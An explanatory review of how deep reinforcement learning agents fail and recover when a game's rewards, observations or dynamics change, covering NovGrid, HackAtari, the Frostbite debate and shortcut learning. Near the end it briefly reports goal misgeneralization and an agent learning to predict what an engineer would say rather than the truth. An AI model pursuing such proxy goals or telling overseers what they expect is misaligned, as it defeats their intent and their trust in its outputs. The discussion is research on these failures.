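# How deep reinforcement learning agents fail and recover when rewards or states change

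## What counts as a change, and how is recovery measured?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a real machine, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever has earned the most reward so far. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the decisions. These agents have beaten strong human players at Go, StarCraft and many Atari games, but nearly always in test environments that worked the same way as the training environment. When the two differ, scores often collapse, and a 2016 paper by Brenden Lake and colleagues made this inflexibility a central criticism of deep learning. How bad the collapse is and how good the recovery is depend on what changed, how it was introduced and which part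 of the score curve is examined.

### The learning loop in a small game

*Door Key*, a small game from the Farama Foundation's MiniGrid collection, contains all the parts of the problem. A wall with a locked door divides a square grid. The agent must pick up a key, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick things up and open doors. At every step it receives an observation, picks an action, and receives a new observation and a reward. The observation covers only a seven-by-seven window of squares, while the state of the game includes the whole grid, the object the agent carries and whether the door is locked.

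MiniGrid rewards the agent only for reaching the goal. *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this reward as 1 − 0.9 × (steps used ÷ steps allowed), with no reward for running out of time or walking into lava. With a limit of 640 steps, reaching the goal in 20 steps gives a reward of about 0.97. Picking up the key gives no reward, which makes the game hard to learn because the agent must complete the whole sequence by chance before it receives any reward.

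The rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes is its policy. A good policy cannot go by the next reward alone, because in this game every reward before the last step is zero. It has to go by the return, the sum of all future rewards, in which a discount factor γ slightly below 1 makes later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

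A value function estimates this sum. The form that matters most here, Q(s, a), is the return to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values needs no further plan: it takes the action with the highest one. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, sets out Q-learning, the classic way to learn these numbers, as a single correction after each step:

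$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The bracket holds the error in the old estimate, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus that estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of the error each update corrects. Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, all values start at zero and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The first success raises the value of the final step to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The second success raises the value of the step before it to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. With repeated successes, value spreads backwards from the goal to the door and then from the door to the key.

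A table can hold the Q-values of a tiny game but not an entry for every possible camera image, so a deep Q-network uses a neural network to compute the values from the observation. Because all observations share the same network weights, one correction also changes the values of many similar observations, which can help or hurt. To stabilize training, a replay buffer stores past experience and supplies random samples of it, and a frozen copy of the network, updated only occasionally, supplies the targets. Other methods adjust the policy directly. One of these, proximal policy optimization (PPO), limits how far each update can move the policy and is the most common baseline in the experiments below. Deep Q-networks and PPO are both model-free, meaning they learn values or a policy without learning how the world works. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts next states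 and rewards, and uses it to plan or practise.

### The parts that can change

Formally, the game is a Markov decision process, $M = \langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P, the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state after an action in the current one. R is the reward function. If the agent sees only part of the state, the definition also includes an observation function. Textbook theory assumes that all of these stay fixed. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) lets transitions, rewards, observations and available actions each depend on time, so each is a possible kind of change.

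If the reward changes, it might move from the green square to a red one. Keys and doors still work as before, so everything the agent has learned about how the grid behaves stays true, and only its value estimates are wrong. If the observations change, perhaps because someone repaints the walls or a sensor degrades, the right actions stay the same, but the network receives inputs unlike those it trained on. If the dynamics change, the yellow key may stop opening the door, or the floor may become slippery. Changes to the agent's own body also count as dynamics changes, since Balloch treats everything except the agent's decision-making as part of the environment, including its limbs and sensors. Finally, the game may gain a new room or tool.

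These categories can overlap. Under MiniGrid's standard rule, touching lava only ends the episode, so making lava harmless is a change of dynamics. If touching lava also carries a penalty of −1, making it harmless changes the reward as well.

The changes in this list can also be classified as virtual or real drift, a distinction from the wider study of changing data. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) defines virtual drift as a change in which the agent meets new observations but the best response to any given observation stays the same. In real drift, the same observation now requires a different action. For example, suppose a robot earns 10 points for touching a certain object. The drift is virtual if a different object appears that the robot should leave alone, and real if touching the original object starts to bring punishment. With enough variety in training,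 one policy can in principle respond correctly both before and after a virtual drift, but no policy that uses only the current observation can do so for a real one. The agent has to change its behaviour or use some memory of what happened recently.

That last possibility rests on a second way of describing change, which Khetarpal and colleagues present alongside the first. In this view, the rules of the world stay fixed, but the agent cannot see part of the state. Which key works today is a hidden variable, and the agent must form a belief about it from its history. Both descriptions fit the same events. The hidden-variable view is most useful when the agent trained on many values of the variable and so had the chance to learn which clues indicate its value. It is less useful for changes that have no precedent in training.

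### How a change arrives

In *NS-Gym*, a software toolkit for testing agents in changing environments, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between telling an agent that something has changed and telling it the new value. In their example, an agent on a frozen lake moves in its intended direction only with some probability. When the ice becomes slicker, the agent may be told only that something has changed, told the size of the change as well, given a complete up-to-date model of the lake, or told nothing. In the last case, the change is unannounced, and the agent must discover it from its own experience.

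Much of the theory assumes the easier cases. Keplinger and colleagues tabulate eleven earlier formulations of the problem. Six assume that the agent receives notice, and four assume that it does not. Three of those four concern bandits, simplified problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs and has no state to move through.

The timing of a change matters as much as notice of it. A key that stops working overnight is an abrupt change. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) studies gradual change, in which a hidden parameter of the dynamics drifts smoothly, for instance along a noisy sine wave, and so returns to earlier values. An agent loses nothing by discarding its old behaviour after a lasting change, but it benefits from keeping that behaviour if the old conditions will return.

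*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt through memory while their network weights stay fixed, proposes labeling each change by what changes, how it changes over time, and how visible it is. An unannounced switch of reward is "reward/abrupt/partial", because the agent can infer the switch from its rewards after a few interactions. A hidden physical mode that comes and goes is "dynamics/recurring/latent". The labels guard against the common overstatement that an agent can detect a switch of goal because it handles an announced one. Such an agent has shown only that it can use the announcement.

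### Balloch's three kinds of novelty

Balloch studies the hardest combination, a change that is sudden, unannounced and unlike anything in training, and calls it a novelty. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) extends MiniGrid to study novelties under controlled conditions, changing the rules of a game at a chosen episode without telling the agent. The reward for reaching the goal, the number of actions and the size of the observations stay fixed, so NovGrid mainly tests changes in dynamics. It includes eleven ready-made novelties, sorted by their effect on the best solution.

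| Kind | Best solution afterwards | Door-key example | Lava example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Different, but equally long | A different key opens the door | – |
| Shortcut | Shorter | The door no longer needs a key | Deadly lava becomes safe to cross |
| Barrier | Longer | The door needs two keys | Safe lava becomes deadly |

The three kinds of change put different demands on an agent. A delta change makes the game no harder, but the old policy fails outright because the agent brings the wrong key to the door. A barrier also breaks the old policy, and the agent must learn a longer solution than the one it knew. After a typical shortcut, the old policy still works as well as before. The agent walks around the lava, reaches the goal and collects its usual reward, and nothing in its experience indicates that a better route exists.

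These kinds describe how a change affects the best solution, not how well the old policy performs afterward. For example, one of the eleven novelties makes the agent move two squares for each forward command. This counts as a shortcut because the goal is now fewer commands away, but a policy that relies on single steps may overshoot its turns and do worse than before.

### Measuring the fall and the climb back

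Four numbers describe an agent's score curve around a change. The zero-shot drop is the score before the change minus the score right after it, before any learning. Recovery time is the amount of experience the agent needs to get close to the best score possible after the change. The final score is the level where the curve settles. The area lost is the total gap between the best possible score and the actual score, summed over every step since the change.

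Run and Ding put recovery time into a formula. For a change at time τ,

$$T_{\text{rec}} = \min\{\,k \ge 0 : \bar{J}_{\tau+k} \ge \alpha\, \bar{J}^{*}_{\tau+k}\,\}$$

where $\bar{J}$ is the agent's score averaged over a short window, $\bar{J}^{*}$ is the score of an ideal policy for the new conditions over the same window, and α is a chosen fraction such as 0.95. Area lost corresponds closely to what theorists call dynamic regret, the total shortfall against an ideal policy that switches the moment the world does.

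One number is not enough to measure recovery, as two hypothetical agents show. Both score 100 before a change, and 100 remains possible after it. Agent A falls to 20 and recovers in a straight line over 10,000 steps. Its total loss is the triangular area between its score and 100, which is ½ × 80 × 10,000 = 400,000 point-steps. Agent B falls only to 70 but takes 60,000 steps to recover, also in a straight line, so it loses ½ × 30 × 60,000 = 900,000 point-steps. Agent A loses less than half as much as Agent B, even though its score falls further.

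The ranking depends on when the test ends. After 5,000 steps, A has lost 300,000 point-steps and B about 144,000, and B continues to look better until about step 15,300. If the scores are averaged over a million steps, A scores 99.6 and B 99.1, and both seem unaffected. Run and Ding object to average return because it combines the interval that matters with a long stretch of ordinary performance. Area lost can also be the same for a short, deep drop and a long, shallow one, even though depth is what matters for a robot that breaks if its score ever touches 20.

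Whether an agent has recovered can depend on how recovery is measured. In the first NovGrid experiment, Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 500,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with two keys, then switched which key opened the door. The agent's score fell to about 0.05, close to the zero that random actions earn, and rose to 0.22 after one more episode of learning. It levelled off at 0.8 after about 300,000 steps, below its earlier level, although the new best route was not longer than the old one. The agent therefore took about 300,000 steps to recover if recovery means reaching its new plateau, but it had not recovered by the end of the experiment if recovery means reaching the best possible score.

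Published figures often use the more lenient measure. In *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023) define "adaptive efficiency" as the number of steps an agent takes to reach 95 per cent of its own final level. An agent that quickly settles at a mediocre level does well on this measure, so the final score has to be reported with it. Balloch's dissertation also excludes every run that failed to converge on either the old game or the new one, which makes methods that often fail look better than they are. The definition of "resilience" varies too. In the 2022 paper it is the unadapted agent's lead over a random agent in the changed game, so higher is better, whereas in the dissertation it is the drop from the agent's earlier maximum, so lower is better.

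Which agent recovers faster can also depend on whether recovery is counted in game steps or policy updates. After a change of keys on an eight-by-eight grid, Balloch, Peng and colleagues found that PPO needed 2.25 million game steps to recover, while DreamerV2, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned world model, needed 530,000. But PPO needed only 2.25 million policy updates, compared with 382 million for DreamerV2. Game steps are the more relevant measure when each step wears out a robot, and policy updates are more relevant when computing time is scarce. PPO's recovery time also rose from 300,000 steps on a smaller grid to 2.25 million on the larger one, so an algorithm's recovery time in one game is little guide to its recovery time in another.

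Research on lifelong learning, in which an agent meets a series of tasks, often reports less than a full performance curve. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) measures transfer as a "jumpstart", the change in performance at the start of a new block of learning. This gives a single number that is easy to compute and compare. By this measure, agent B, which falls to 70, does better than agent A.

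### Robustness and adaptation

Robustness means losing little performance when a change comes, while adaptation means altering behaviour to suit the change. Balloch describes the usual way to make an agent robust as training it on many variations, so that a new one disturbs it less. The method is simple, but a complex environment can require an unmanageable variety of training conditions, and the resulting behaviour tolerates new conditions without necessarily making the best of them. Adaptation does not require anyone to have foreseen the type of change, but the agent must gather new experience while it performs badly.

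In the lava maze experiments of Balloch and colleagues, DreamerV2 was robust to a change but did not adapt to it. It scored 0.965 while the lava was deadly. When the lava became safe, its old route still led to the goal, so its score did not drop and it would have scored perfectly on a test of robustness. But a shorter route, worth 0.991, now ran across the lava. PPO found this route after about 139,000 steps, while DreamerV2 had not found it after 2.5 million, and repeated runs ended the same way. DreamerV2 never stepped on the safe lava, so its world model kept predicting harm, and its policy, which trained only on those predictions, kept to the old route. The difference in score is small, but under MiniGrid's reward rule it means that the new route was about a quarter as long as the old one. The experiment covers one small maze and a few runs per agent, which is enough to show that an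 agent can be perfectly robust without adapting at all. PPO showed the reverse pattern after the change of keys, losing almost all of its score at first and later recovering substantially.

Skill at learning a game the first time does not predict skill at relearning it. Balloch compared eleven PPO-based agents that differed in how they explore, meaning how they try actions other than the one that currently looks best. Those that added randomness or deliberately sought varied experience tended to learn the original game more slowly but adapt to the changed one most efficiently. Success with one kind of change also did not carry over to another. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, recovered from the change of keys in 965,000 steps, compared with 1.5 million for plain PPO. When the lava became safe, it had the worst combined score of all eleven, 0.77 compared with PPO's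 0.97, with a wide spread between runs.

The design of a test therefore determines which ability it can detect. Run and Ding point out that an agent may do well on new tasks that each stay fixed and still fail when a task changes halfway through, because only a mid-task change makes its earlier evidence outdated. Clearing the agent's memory at the moment of the change removes this difficulty. If the test also freezes the network's weights and scores the agent immediately, as many tests on altered video games do, it measures only the zero-shot drop and ranks agents A and B in the wrong order.

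## How badly do trained agents fail when a familiar game changes?

The best-known evidence comes from Atari video games, which researchers have used to train deep agents for more than a decade. People can play the same altered versions, so researchers can compare the agents' losses with those of human players. The argument that made such failures a prominent issue concerned a single game and came before most of this evidence.

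### The Frostbite challenge

In Frostbite, the player hops between drifting ice floes. Each landing on a white floe turns it blue and adds a block to an igloo. The player must enter the finished igloo before time runs out, while avoiding birds, crabs and a polar bear. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used the game to compare people with DQN, the original deep Q-network. DQN had reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games, but it did badly on Frostbite, which requires planning several steps ahead.

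DQN trained on 200 million frames of the game, or about 924 hours of play. The professional player it competed against had practised for about two hours. In a controlled test, DQN scored less than 10 per cent of the professional's score. Later versions reached 83 and 96 per cent, but they also learned slowly. The version that reached 83 per cent scored 46 per cent after 231 hours, 19 per cent after 116 hours and under 3.5 per cent after two hours. Random play scores about 1.5 per cent.

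Two of the paper's authors also tried the game. After watching about two minutes of expert play, they scored 3,520 and 4,060 points within roughly five minutes of practice, and 7,810 and 6,710 within 20 minutes. The professional averaged 4,335. The trial was informal, and both players knew what they hoped to show. Other beginners do less well; volunteers in a 2025 study described below averaged 1,373 points after 10 to 15 minutes of practice.

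Lake and colleagues cared about flexibility as much as speed. They listed goals that a Frostbite player could take up at once: get the lowest possible score, finish as close as possible to 300 points without going over, catch as many fish as possible, touch every floe exactly once, or beat a friend by only a little. DQN cannot receive such an instruction because its only input is the screen. Its Q-values predict only game points, with no separate predictions for fish or floes. These examples are all announced changes of reward, since somebody tells the player the new goal.

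Lake and colleagues wrote that, without retraining, changing the colours of objects or the goals of the network "would have devastating consequences on performance". They reported no experiment to support this. Their claim also combines two predictions that need separate tests, since a new colour changes only the observations and a new goal changes the reward.

### What the commentators disputed

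The journal printed replies from other researchers alongside the final paper in 2017. In one of them, *Building on prior knowledge without building it in*, Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues pointed out that the Atari network started from scratch on every game, whereas people build each skill on earlier ones. Comparing the network's 924 hours of practice with a person's two therefore leaves out the person's years of other experience. Lake and colleagues would not disagree, because they themselves say people learn quickly by bringing knowledge of objects and of other people's intentions to any new game.

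Researchers disagreed about where that knowledge should come from. Hansen and colleagues expected a network to acquire it through general learning on many related tasks. Someone learning chess also learns to predict the opponent's moves and explain positions, and a single game gives feedback on all of this. Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind, the company that built DQN, agreed in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017) that flexible behaviour depends on internal models of the world. But they wanted agents to learn those models with as little hand-engineering as possible. A designer can copy a model of physics from a mature science, but no such science exists for Japanese cuisine or ice skating. Even the game Frostbite draws on knowledge of igloos, cold water and polar bears.

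Botvinick and colleagues also noted that the amount of data model-free agents needed had already fallen since DQN, and later research on Atari has supported this. They argued that networks trained on many problems could learn to adapt quickly to new ones, but the game-variation tests below did not use this kind of training.

Tessler, Goodman and Frank (2017), in *Avoiding frostbite*, replied that people learn quickly partly because they learn from others, through demonstration and language. The two authors who played Frostbite had watched an expert first, so their scores do not show how quickly a person learns the game alone.

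Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) responded in *Ingredients of intelligence*, sorting the disagreements into three questions: whether the key abilities are innate or learned, whether human knowledge forms coherent theories or fragments, and whether that knowledge is symbolic. These disputes are about the remedy, and neither the DeepMind group nor Hansen and colleagues denied that DQN would fail if a game's colours or goals changed.

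### The first tests

In 2017, Ken Kansky and colleagues trained a standard deep agent on Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They then moved the paddle higher up the screen or put a wall in the middle. The agent's scores fell sharply, although a person would hardly need to relearn anything. They also tested their own method, Schema Networks, which learns explicit rules of cause and effect, and its scores fell much less.

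Many Atari games include alternative modes and difficulty settings that change details such as the speed of traffic or the behaviour of enemies. In 2018 Jesse Farebrother and colleagues used these variations to test DQN agents and found that agents trained on one mode did poorly on others. Standard techniques against overfitting, which discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

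Also in 2018, Sam Witty and colleagues placed agents trained on the maze game Amidar in situations slightly different from those the agents reached through their own play. The agents often chose badly, even though the researchers had not searched for situations that would defeat them. This suggests that an agent's high score can depend on staying on the narrow set of paths its own policy produces.

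Many of the new game modes in these tests are harder than the originals, and a person's score might fall on them too. A lower score could therefore reflect the added difficulty rather than the agent having learned the wrong thing.

### HackAtari makes the games easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) removed much of this ambiguity by testing agents on simplified games. It used HackAtari, a suite of altered Atari games from an earlier paper, *HackAtari* (2024). The games' source code is not public, so HackAtari changes a game while it runs by overwriting values in the console's memory. It can hold a car still, recolour a paddle or remove an enemy. The suite has more than 224 variations across 33 games.

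The main experiment covered 17 games, with published scores for 32 variations. The paper's text gives the number of variations as 30, but a caption and the full list both give 32. The agents included DQN and three algorithms derived from it, as well as PPO and IMPALA, a method that gathers experience from many copies of the game in parallel. Most had trained on 200 million frames of the original game. Each then played 30 episodes of every variation with its weights frozen and no signal that the game had changed.

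To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculated performance change as

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}$$

where M is the player's score and R is the score of random actions in the same version of the game. A value of −100 per cent means that the player has fallen to the level of random actions. On Frostbite, for instance, the variation lines up the ice floes and holds them still. DQN's score fell from 5,431 to 198, and the random score fell from 71 to 7.5. DQN's performance change is therefore (190.5 − 5,360) ÷ 5,360, or about −96 per cent.

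For the human comparison, volunteers practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. The study used 15 games with one variation each. The paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number of participants. According to its appendix, 160 people finished, and the researchers analysed 128 after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble, which left about eight or nine people per game.

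The table gives a selection of the average scores before and after each change.

| Game | Change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stand still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Freeway | All cars stop | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing | The player's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
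| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts disappear | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | The maze has a new layout | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| StarGunner | Mountains disappear | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games: Amidar, Asterix, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Kangaroo, Pong, River Raid, Seaquest, Space Invaders and StarGunner. They declined slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation replaces two banks with police cars, and by about 37 per cent on Ms. Pac-Man, where it introduces a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that tiredness or memorized routes may explain this larger drop. The deep agents lost between 67 and 98 per cent on the same maze.

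DQN had higher raw scores than the human group on 14 of the 15 original games, but the human group outscored DQN on 13 of the 15 variations, though by small margins in a few cases. The people were casual players with less than an hour of practice.

### Where agents failed and where they did not

Results now strongly support the part of Lake and colleagues' prediction that concerns changes in appearance. Making a boxer red dropped every deep agent's score from at least 77 to slightly below zero. Changing the colours in River Raid cut DQN's score from 14,030 points to 439, well below the 1,476 that random actions earn. But the effect depends on which object changes. In Breakout, DQN and PPO played about as well as before when all the bricks were red, but both fell to 4 points when the paddle and ball were red.

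Very small changes in position can also lower an agent's score. When HackAtari moved the shields in Space Invaders one pixel to the right, DQN's average score fell from 4,173 to 1,314. PPO's score did not fall, although it had started much lower than DQN's.

Some collapses followed changes to how the game behaves. In Pong, agents had learned to infer the ball's position from the opponent's paddle, and they did badly once that paddle stopped moving as expected. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to reach her joey, but she also earns points for punching monkeys, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents concentrate on the fighting. Removing the monkeys makes the rescue safe but also removes a source of points, so part of this collapse reflects the behavior that the original scoring encouraged.

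IMPALA held up better than the other deep agents. It lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games in the human study, but its average over the full set of variations stayed above human level, which is based on expert human scores on the original games. IMPALA could lose much of its score and still beat the experts in games where it had started far above them. In Breakout with the red paddle and ball, for example, it lost three quarters of its score but still earned 76 points, about two and a half times the expert's 30.5.

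The count of 10 games also includes two that provide little evidence of lost skill. In Bowling, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but the formula counts this as a loss because random actions scored about 90 on the easier version. In Frostbite, IMPALA scored only 281 points on the original game, compared with more than 5,000 for DQN. IMPALA had learned very little to begin with, so its fall to zero is weaker evidence than DQN's.

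Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's training method may explain its relative robustness, but their experiment did not vary the parts of that method separately. They also tested agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. Colour changes had little effect on these agents, as one would expect, but most gameplay changes still reduced their performance. SCoBots, the best of the group, lost about 20 per cent of its performance on average.

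### How far the comparison with people holds

For the human study, Blüml and colleagues chose 15 variations on which most agents' scores had already dropped and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before. The gap between people and agents on these games is therefore larger than it would be on a typical variation. Some of the 32 variations did the agents no harm. When the flying enemies in StarGunner stood still, DQN's score nearly quadrupled and IMPALA's rose fivefold.

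People also had advantages that the agents lacked. They always played the original game first, and no comparison group played the original a second time, so ordinary practice may explain part of each improvement. Practice could account for the rise from 8 to 10 in Breakout, but it is a less likely explanation for the rise from 2,407 to 13,223 in River Raid, where the variation lets the player shoot only at obstacles that cannot be avoided.

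Players may also have known what had changed, since the sample information page for Freeway describes all cars as stopped. If every player saw such a page, people were told about the change but agents were not. However, the consent form refers to "unknown changes", and the researchers asked participants to identify the modification.

Scores can also mislead. In Asterix, switching the character to Obelix raised the score from random actions from 219 to 2,063, which suggests that each object became worth about nine times as many points. The human average rose fifteenfold, from 1,358 to 20,384, but most of that increase reflects the new scoring. In Boxing, people scored below random actions both before and after the change, so their small improvement shows little about whether they kept a skill.

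These problems cast more doubt on the size of the human advantage than on its direction. The average human score on Frostbite rose more than fivefold on the variation, where its range of uncertainty was wide (1,369 to 15,306). Even the bottom of that range is several times higher than any deep agent's score on the same version, though the agents had trained for hundreds of hours.

### What later agents have overtaken

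Slow learning and low scores, two parts of the original Frostbite comparison, are no longer general limits of deep agents on Atari. By 2020, deep agents had passed the human benchmark on every game in the standard Atari suite. EfficientZero, an agent that Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, passed the human score on the median game of a 26-game set after about two hours of play. It did this by learning a model of each game and using it to plan.

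The DQN agents in the HackAtari study averaged 5,431 points on the original version of Frostbite, more than the 4,335 scored by the professional in the earlier comparison, although the test conditions differed. But they lost 96 per cent of their performance when the ice floes stopped moving.

The other half of the prediction, about goals, still lacks a comparable test. HackAtari mainly alters how games look and behave. A few variations change the points available, but none makes the goal to score as little as possible or to stop at 300 points. The collapses in Boxing and Frostbite therefore do not show how an agent would respond if only the reward function changed.

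The agents' scores also don't measure recovery time, because the researchers had frozen the agents' weights. Each human score, by contrast, covers 15 minutes in which the player could keep learning. At Atari's 60 frames per second, that is 54,000 frames, or 0.027 per cent of the agents' original training. The study did not measure how much of their lost performance the agents could have regained with the same amount of further training.

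## Why does a network that does well in training fail on changed inputs?

Training changes a network's weights so that the agent earns more reward in the situations it meets, whether or not its actions succeed for reasons that hold elsewhere. A network can therefore reach a top score with rules that work only in the training environment. Agents fail on altered games for several reasons, and more than one can apply to the same agent.

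### Shortcuts and the case of Pong

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't the reason that action is right. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many of deep learning's problems are symptoms of relying on shortcuts. They pointed to related problems in animal psychology, education and linguistics, which suggests that shortcuts may be common to all kinds of learning systems.

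Pong is a clear example in reinforcement learning. Each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and the program makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match.

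An agent can therefore return the ball by matching the height of either the ball or the opponent's paddle. The two rules pick the same action in nearly every frame, so any reward for one also strengthens the other. They disagree when the opponent misses, but by then the agent has won the point, so its next move hardly matters. Delfosse and colleagues also suggest that the paddle is the more dependable cue because the ball flickers on the screen.

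Delfosse and colleagues found the shortcut with SCoBots, the object-based agents that later did best of their group in the HackAtari tests. A SCoBot turns the screen into a list of objects, computes relations such as the distance between two objects, and picks its action with a human-readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible but let it keep playing, SCoBots and ordinary deep agents both fell to the level of random play.

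Hiding an object might confuse a network simply because the picture looks strange, so Blüml and colleagues ran a second test that keeps the paddle visible but holds it still whenever the ball travels towards the agent. DQN fell from 19 points to −15 and PPO from 18 to −15. Five of the six deep algorithms ended between −13 and −18, not far above the roughly −21 that random actions earn. IMPALA fell only from 9 to 6, a drop within its margin of error, so an agent can learn Pong without depending on this shortcut.

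Standard diagnostic tools had not revealed the problem. An importance map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), such maps showed a strong Pong agent attending to little besides its own paddle as the ball approached, which suggested that it was exploiting the game's predictability. The maps that Delfosse and colleagues made, however, highlighted the ball and both paddles, as if the agents had learned to play as intended. Such maps don't show how a network uses the information they highlight. A readable decision tree suggested the shortcut, and tests in an altered game confirmed it.

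*Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) explains the mistake in terms of cause and effect. The ball's position determines where both the opponent's paddle and the agent's paddle should go, so the position of the opponent's paddle is correlated with the right action without being a reason for it. Describing the screen as a list of objects does not remove that correlation, which is why SCoBots took the shortcut too.

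### Many rules fit the same training

Delfosse and colleagues repaired their agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects. The new SCoBot had to follow the ball, and it could play both ordinary Pong and the version with a hidden opponent. In ordinary Pong it scored 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 for the agent that relied on the opponent's paddle. The two scores are well within each other's margin of error, so the reward in ordinary Pong could not have determined whether training produced an agent that followed the ball or the paddle.

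Many functions fit the training data equally well but give different answers on other inputs, a problem known as underspecification. The data does not determine which of these functions is the one the designer intended, so the function the network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of rule that its structure and training method tend to find first.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The training reward did not distinguish between seeking lines and seeking yellow objects, because the target was both. They then placed the agent in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow objects.

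Agents do not always prefer colour, either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one of 12 objects, each with its own combination of shape and colour. When these agents later had to choose between objects, shape tended to influence them more than colour, and they favoured crosses most strongly. Small differences in setup can evidently change the rule a network learns, so it is hard to predict a failure from the reward function alone.

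An agent can fail on changed inputs even when all its training feedback was correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns from correct labels from a human engineer. The agent may learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the engineer would be wrong, and training included no such cases.

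### States that the agent never visits

An agent's own behaviour determines most of its training data. Once its policy settles, the agent keeps returning to the same states, and Q-learning corrects only the values of actions it has tried. The network's outputs for other states and actions are by-products of those corrections.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) therefore proposed testing agents separately in states that their own policy reaches, states that only other behaviour would reach, and states that no behaviour could reach. Their Amidar agents, described earlier, chose badly even in states only slightly off their usual path.

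A network can also learn to rely on correlations that hold only because the agent keeps following the same policy, a problem that *Bad Habits* (2023) calls policy confounding. For example, if an agent in the Door Key game always fetches the key before it walks to the door, it always has the key when it arrives, so the network can learn to try the door without checking for the key. If something then puts the agent at the door without the key, this habit fails even though the game has not changed. *Breaking Habits* (2025) therefore separates this problem from changes in rewards, observations or dynamics.

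An agent can learn very little about a game by training on the same sequence of levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 games in which a program generates a practically endless supply of levels. In one experiment, the researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, starting from the first level in every episode, much as in Atari games. In most of the games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

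After a real change, this weakness makes the others worse. If a familiar action has an unfamiliar result, the agent ends up in a state outside its experience, where its next choice is less reliable and may take it even further from the states it has experienced.

### Uncertainty about which world the agent is in

Even a network that avoids shortcuts and explores widely learns from a limited number of levels. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argued that this limit creates a problem that ordinary image classification does not have and that a better network alone cannot solve.

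One example is a guessing game in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name its category. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture. In training, the best policy is to name the correct category at once, and a deep Q-network learned to do so. On new pictures, it sometimes guessed wrong and then repeated the same answer at every following step, because the picture had not changed.

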